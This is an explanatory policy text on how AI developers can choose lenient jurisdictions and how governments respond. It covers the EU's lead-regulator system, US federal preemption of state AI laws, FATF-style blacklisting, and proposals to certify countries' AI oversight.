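Customer checks apply only to companies that a government requires to make them, so a developer can look for a country or US state without that requirement. Governments have tried to remove that option by assigning each company a lead regulator, replacing many local rules with one, and penalising places with weak rules. Researchers have proposed an international body that would certify how well each country oversees AI, but nobody has set it up.

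### One lead authority for each company

Every EU member state has its own regulator for the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. A company that operates in several member states deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its main EU establishment, usually the place where its managers decide how to use personal data. A case then runs as follows:

1. The lead authority investigates and writes a draft decision.
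2. It sends the draft to the other authorities whose residents the case affects. They have four weeks to object.
3. If the lead authority rejects an objection, a board of all the national regulators votes on the dispute, and the result is binding.
4. The lead authority issues the final decision, which holds throughout the EU.

The EU's lead-regulator system spares companies from parallel investigations of the same conduct. But Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the regulator of a country of about 5.5 million people became the lead privacy regulator for much of the industry. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that Ireland had left 98% of its 164 major cross-border cases unresolved. The Irish regulator disputed the count.

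In the WhatsApp case, the European Data Protection Board was able to correct a lenient draft decision but had little power to make the Irish regulator produce it sooner. Ireland began investigating the messaging service in December 2018 and took two years to propose a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Other regulators objected, the board largely sided with them, and the final fine in September 2021 was €225 million.

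A company can also change its lead authority by reorganising. In March 2023, Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. Italy could act alone because OpenAI had no main establishment in the EU. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. In February 2024, an Irish subsidiary took over responsibility for European users' data, which made Ireland's regulator the lead authority. OpenAI may have had other reasons to choose Ireland, but Italy could now issue a similar order only as a temporary emergency measure.

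In November 2025, the EU responded to the delays by adopting a regulation on GDPR procedure. From April 2027, authorities will generally have 15 months to investigate cross-border cases, plus up to 12 more for the most complex ones. The lead authority must also share its view of the main issues early, so the other authorities can object before it has spent years on a draft. The reform does not change which authority leads, and a regulator with too few investigators could still miss the deadline.

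The AI Act keeps any single country from controlling enforcement. The Commission alone supervises developers of general-purpose models, so they cannot choose their regulator through where they put their headquarters. The 2026 amendments extended its role to many AI systems that a company builds on its own model. For most other high-risk systems, any national authority can act first. If France restricts a dangerous hiring program, it notifies the other member states and the Commission. If none of them objects within three months, every member state must restrict the program too. Otherwise, the Commission decides.

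A single slow authority cannot block action everywhere, though a company may face several investigations at once. For general-purpose models, the European Commission could still hold up enforcement, because no national regulator can step in if it is short of staff or reluctant to confront an American company.

### One rule for the whole United States

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that called for federal regulation of AI to replace a mix of state requirements, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. Congress had declined to block state AI laws in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing them.

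A president cannot repeal a state law, though Congress can override one by statute and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The order therefore relied on lawsuits and the threat of withheld funding. It directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and restrict those states' access to billions of dollars in broadband funding, S&P Global reported. In January 2026 the attorney general created an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, arguing in a Justice Department memo that 50 different regimes make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups".

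The order singled out a Colorado law, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case in April, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department objected in particular to an exemption for systems that increase diversity. It argued that the exemption let companies treat people differently by race or sex without the justification the Constitution requires, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains.

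Colorado agreed not to enforce its AI Act against xAI while the court considered a request to block the law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the state had repealed the law by July, although a new federal proposal still targeted it. Federal pressure may have contributed to the repeal, but Colorado's legislators also had their own doubts, since they had already postponed the law in 2025, before the order.

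Minnesota has held out longer. Its ban on AI "nudification" took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI had sued days earlier, arguing that the ban violated free speech, and the Justice Department filed in support of the company, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 September a judge refused to suspend the law, finding that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge mainly faulted xAI for waiting three months to sue and did not consider whether the law was constitutional. xAI has appealed.

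A federal statute would override state laws more reliably, but its effect would depend on what it replaced them with. Suppose California requires AI developers to publish a safety plan and Ohio does not.

| Federal choice | Duty that protects Californians | Duty that protects Ohioans | Do the states still differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | State duty | None | Yes |
| Override with no replacement | None | None | No |
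| Federal duty that replaces state law | Federal duty | Federal duty | No |
| Federal minimum that states may exceed | Federal duty, plus any stricter state duty | Federal duty | Possibly |

A federal override of state AI laws that sets no replacement rules ends arbitrage between states only because it leaves no state rules to avoid. It takes away the states' power to act without giving any to a federal agency.

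In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise that would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, it would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the draft, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

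The draft would suspend only state laws on AI *development*, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would probably suspend California's duties for frontier developers, but not a state's rules on how a hospital uses a chatbot. Other laws would be harder to classify. For example, a developer told to stop its model from producing fake nudes might have to retrain it, and could argue that the state was regulating development. Companies would then have a reason to make the same argument about as many duties as possible.

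Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws have a reasonable point about cost, because a start-up with ten employees cannot track legislation in 50 state capitals. They can also object that the California effect may let one state set national policy, even though people in other states cannot vote there. Opponents reply that the states are filling a gap that Congress left. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move against state AI laws since December 2025 and contends that no president or agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

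Both sides could accept a federal duty that matched the strictest state laws, if Congress could agree on one. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the differences between states to persist but think the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Trump could veto a bill he considered too strict, so the lawsuits may matter more than legislation until 2029.

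### Listing countries with weak controls

The US federal government can sue Colorado, but no government can sue a foreign country for having weak AI laws. The best-known alternative to suing is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. About once a decade, experts from other countries and international bodies check each country's laws and whether officials apply them.

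A country that does badly may go on one of two public lists. The "grey list" is for countries that have agreed to fix their weaknesses under an action plan, and the "black list" is for those that have not. In early 2021, nineteen countries were on the grey list and only Iran and North Korea were on the black list.

The FATF asks banks to take extra care with countries on the black list, and can ask governments to impose further restrictions. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) points out that it makes no such request for countries on the grey list. Any harm from grey-listing therefore comes from banks and investors that choose to avoid the country. For example, a bank in Paris may find it cheaper to drop a client in Kampala than to prove to its supervisor that the client is honest.

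*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, examined 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. It found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country joined the grey list. The estimate comes from a statistical method that selects which other influences to control for, such as growth, exchange rates and world interest rates.

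That percentage refers to quarterly GDP. A country that produces $100 billion a year produces about $25 billion a quarter, so its inflows would fall by about $1.9 billion in a quarter. The simpler comparison in the same paper shows inflows dropping sharply around the listing and then recovering, which suggests investors overreact at first.

In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank study, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimate the fall at 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million in the same example. The smaller figure is unsurprising, because they tried to separate the effect of the announcement from the adjustments banks make during an evaluation. Countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after leaving the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

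Other researchers doubt that blacklisting has any general effect. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, reran models that had appeared to show one and found no significant correlation between listing and bank lending, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. They suggest that banks pay little attention to the FATF's lists because they have dozens of other lists to consult and can buy detailed reports on individual clients. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, compared listed countries with weighted averages of similar ones and found that blacklisting lowered GDP per head in only a third of the listed countries.

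Countries get on the list because they have weak institutions, which also deter investors, so researchers struggle to separate the effect of listing from the effect of weak institutions. Together, the studies indicate that listing probably causes some loss of capital in some countries, but they do not support using 7.6% as a forecast for the next country listed.

The threat of listing may work even if listing does little harm. Case-Ruchala and Nance argue that governments change their laws because they believe that listing will hurt them. But many then fail to make their banks follow the new rules. Lagarda and Verastegui measured lost capital but did not test whether money laundering fell. A government worried about an AI blacklist could pass a model law and hire nobody to enforce it.

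The FATF's grey list places a burden on poorer countries. In the most recent completed round of evaluations, it included 22 of Africa's 54 states, which stayed on it for about three years on average, according to the Commonwealth Lawyers Association. South Africa was added in February 2023, when only eight of its serious weaknesses remained. RUSI's *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing* argues that the standard criteria don't account for how much less money and staff poorer countries have. A contributor to Afronomicslaw, a forum on international economic law, complains that leading suppliers of financial secrecy such as Singapore and Luxembourg have never been listed. The anti-corruption centre U4 notes that most FATF members are rich and that poorer countries take part mainly through regional bodies.

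The FATF has accepted part of this criticism. The criteria it announced for its next round give priority to its own members, high-income countries and those with financial sectors above $10 billion (FATF, 2024). It will normally leave out the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk, and it expects the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists. By June 2026, the countries whose progress it had reviewed included Monaco and the British Virgin Islands as well as Haiti and South Sudan.

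An AI blacklist would have to work through companies other than banks. Cloud providers and chip sellers could fill that role, since a country that wants data centres needs both. A small state that only lets nudify operators register companies has no data-centre investment to lose. A blacklist could not easily put pressure on the US or China, because their own companies supply most of what it would withhold.

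### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a country earn approval before its AI industry can trade freely, whereas a blacklist names the worst offenders. A new International AI Organization would agree minimum standards with governments, check whether each country had written them into law and could enforce them, and certify those that passed. Each country's own regulator would continue to supervise its developers.

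The proposal is modeled on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground planes, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls below the international standard. China and the EU have related rules. Similarly, ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fail to meet the International Maritime Organization's standards.

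For AI, certified countries would refuse to import products with AI from an uncertified country anywhere in their supply chain, and could refuse to export advanced chips to uncertified countries. Suppose a country with no safety rules attracts a developer that trains a medical model. A German manufacturer that built the model into a scanner could not sell the scanner in France. The developer would lose its best customers, and the host country would have a reason to regulate it. In the break-even formula, certification raises *L*, the profit lost by moving, without anyone having to collect a fine.

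Governments often fail to enforce agreements because each hopes another will take on the burden of punishing a violator. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making the trade ban a condition of certification. A country that kept buying from an uncertified country would lose its own certificate, so enforcement would be the default. But the arrangement could unravel if one or two large markets left.

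In one proposed example, the standards might require countries to license models trained with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A small country without the engineers to check compliance could ask the international body to monitor its companies. A country with leading developers would inspect them itself, which would help keep their technical secrets from rivals.

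The import ban would be much harder to enforce than a landing ban. Aviation officials can see which country an airline comes from, but customs officers cannot tell which model helped design a scanner or runs in its software. Online services do not pass through customs at all. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is difficult to control and that trade controls would have to develop further. The chip export ban looks more practical because chips are easier to track than software.

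Powerful countries also disagree about who should lead in AI, whereas they agree that planes should not crash, and the nuclear powers agree that few others should have nuclear weapons. Some might use inspections to learn about a rival's models. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the most advanced AI countries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. That might persuade the US and China to join, but it would invite the complaint that poorer countries already make about the FATF.

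Three years later, governments have built some of the foundations but no certification body. A series of summits that began in Britain in 2023 led to the international scientific report by Bengio and colleagues, with experts nominated by more than 30 countries. British and American government institutes jointly tested an OpenAI model before its 2024 release. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature the same year, but it has no trade penalty.

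The US chip rule of November 2026 comes closest to the export half of the plan because it singles out five countries. But the US government chose those countries on its own, and it did so because of the risk of chip diversion rather than because of their AI laws. Passing a law that requires safety tests would therefore not take Malaysia off the list.

Other writers prefer mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's approval of a product. Marwala, of the United Nations University, considers a single global regulator unlikely and proposes "governance passports", records that any country could check to see how a developer trained and tested a model. *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), a Völkerrechtsblog post by the law student Aryan Sharma, points to a precedent in EU privacy law, under which the European Commission can declare another country's data protection adequate so that personal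 data can flow there freely.

Mutual recognition would reduce the burden of fragmented regulation, but it could also encourage regulator shopping. If France had to accept approvals from every partner, a developer would apply to the most lenient one. Recognition therefore needs audits like those Trager and colleagues propose, or a right to stop accepting a partner's approvals. The partners' rules also need to have similar aims. China's rules concentrate on controlling content, so a French regulator would learn little from a Chinese approval about whether a hiring program discriminates.

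### Differences worth keeping

Some differences between authorities are useful, though all these repairs treat differences as a problem. In 2025 four US states regulated mental health chatbots in four different ways, and in a few years researchers could compare how users fared under each. A single national rule would have prevented that comparison. But somebody has to measure the results, and apparently nobody had done so for the states' rules on self-driving tests before the Tempe crash.

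Differences between countries' rules also limit the damage from a bad one. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argues that international banking standards pushed banks everywhere towards the same strategies, so a mistake in the standards endangered them all at once. An AI treaty written in 2023 might have fixed the licensing threshold at 10<sup>24</sup> operations. DeepSeek's V3 passed that level in 2024. If changing the threshold needed every member's consent, the treaty might still require licences for models that now pose little danger. Trager and colleagues expect regulators to adjust the threshold, but governments that disagree about AI may not agree on a change.

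Self-government is a reason to let countries keep different rules, even when nobody learns from the differences. Countries disagree about how much speech to restrict, how far the police may use face recognition, and whether an employer or an applicant should bear the risk of a software error. A democracy can reasonably choose more risk for itself than its neighbour would accept. This argument is much weaker when the people who bear the risk live elsewhere and had no vote.

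The case for a common rule therefore depends largely on where the harm falls.

| Harm | Where it falls | What a local rule can do |
|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car hits a pedestrian | In the state that let the car onto its roads | Keep unsafe cars off those roads |
| Hiring software rejects applicants unfairly | Mostly where the employer recruits | Bind the employer, wherever the software runs |
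| Someone makes a fake nude | Where the victim lives, possibly abroad | Reach local users and the companies that a foreign service depends on |
| A criminal uses AI to attack a hospital's computers | Possibly in any country | Little, unless the attacker's country helps |
| A terrorist uses a downloaded model to help make a biological weapon | Possibly in every country | Almost nothing once the model is public |

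Arizona and California can safely keep different rules for robotaxis, because each state's own residents bear most of the risk and can vote out the officials who accepted it. The record of the cybercrime conventions suggests that, for fake nudes and cyberattacks, countries need agreements to share evidence more than they need identical laws.

A common minimum standard matters most for the few models that could help someone cause deaths in many countries. A single permissive state could undo other states' precautions by letting a developer release such a model for download, and withdrawing the state's certificate afterwards would not recall copies already downloaded. So governments would have to agree on tests to run before release. Developers in the US and China build most of the strongest models, so an agreement between those two countries would cover most of the danger even if few others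 signed it. An agreement that left out either country would leave a large gap.
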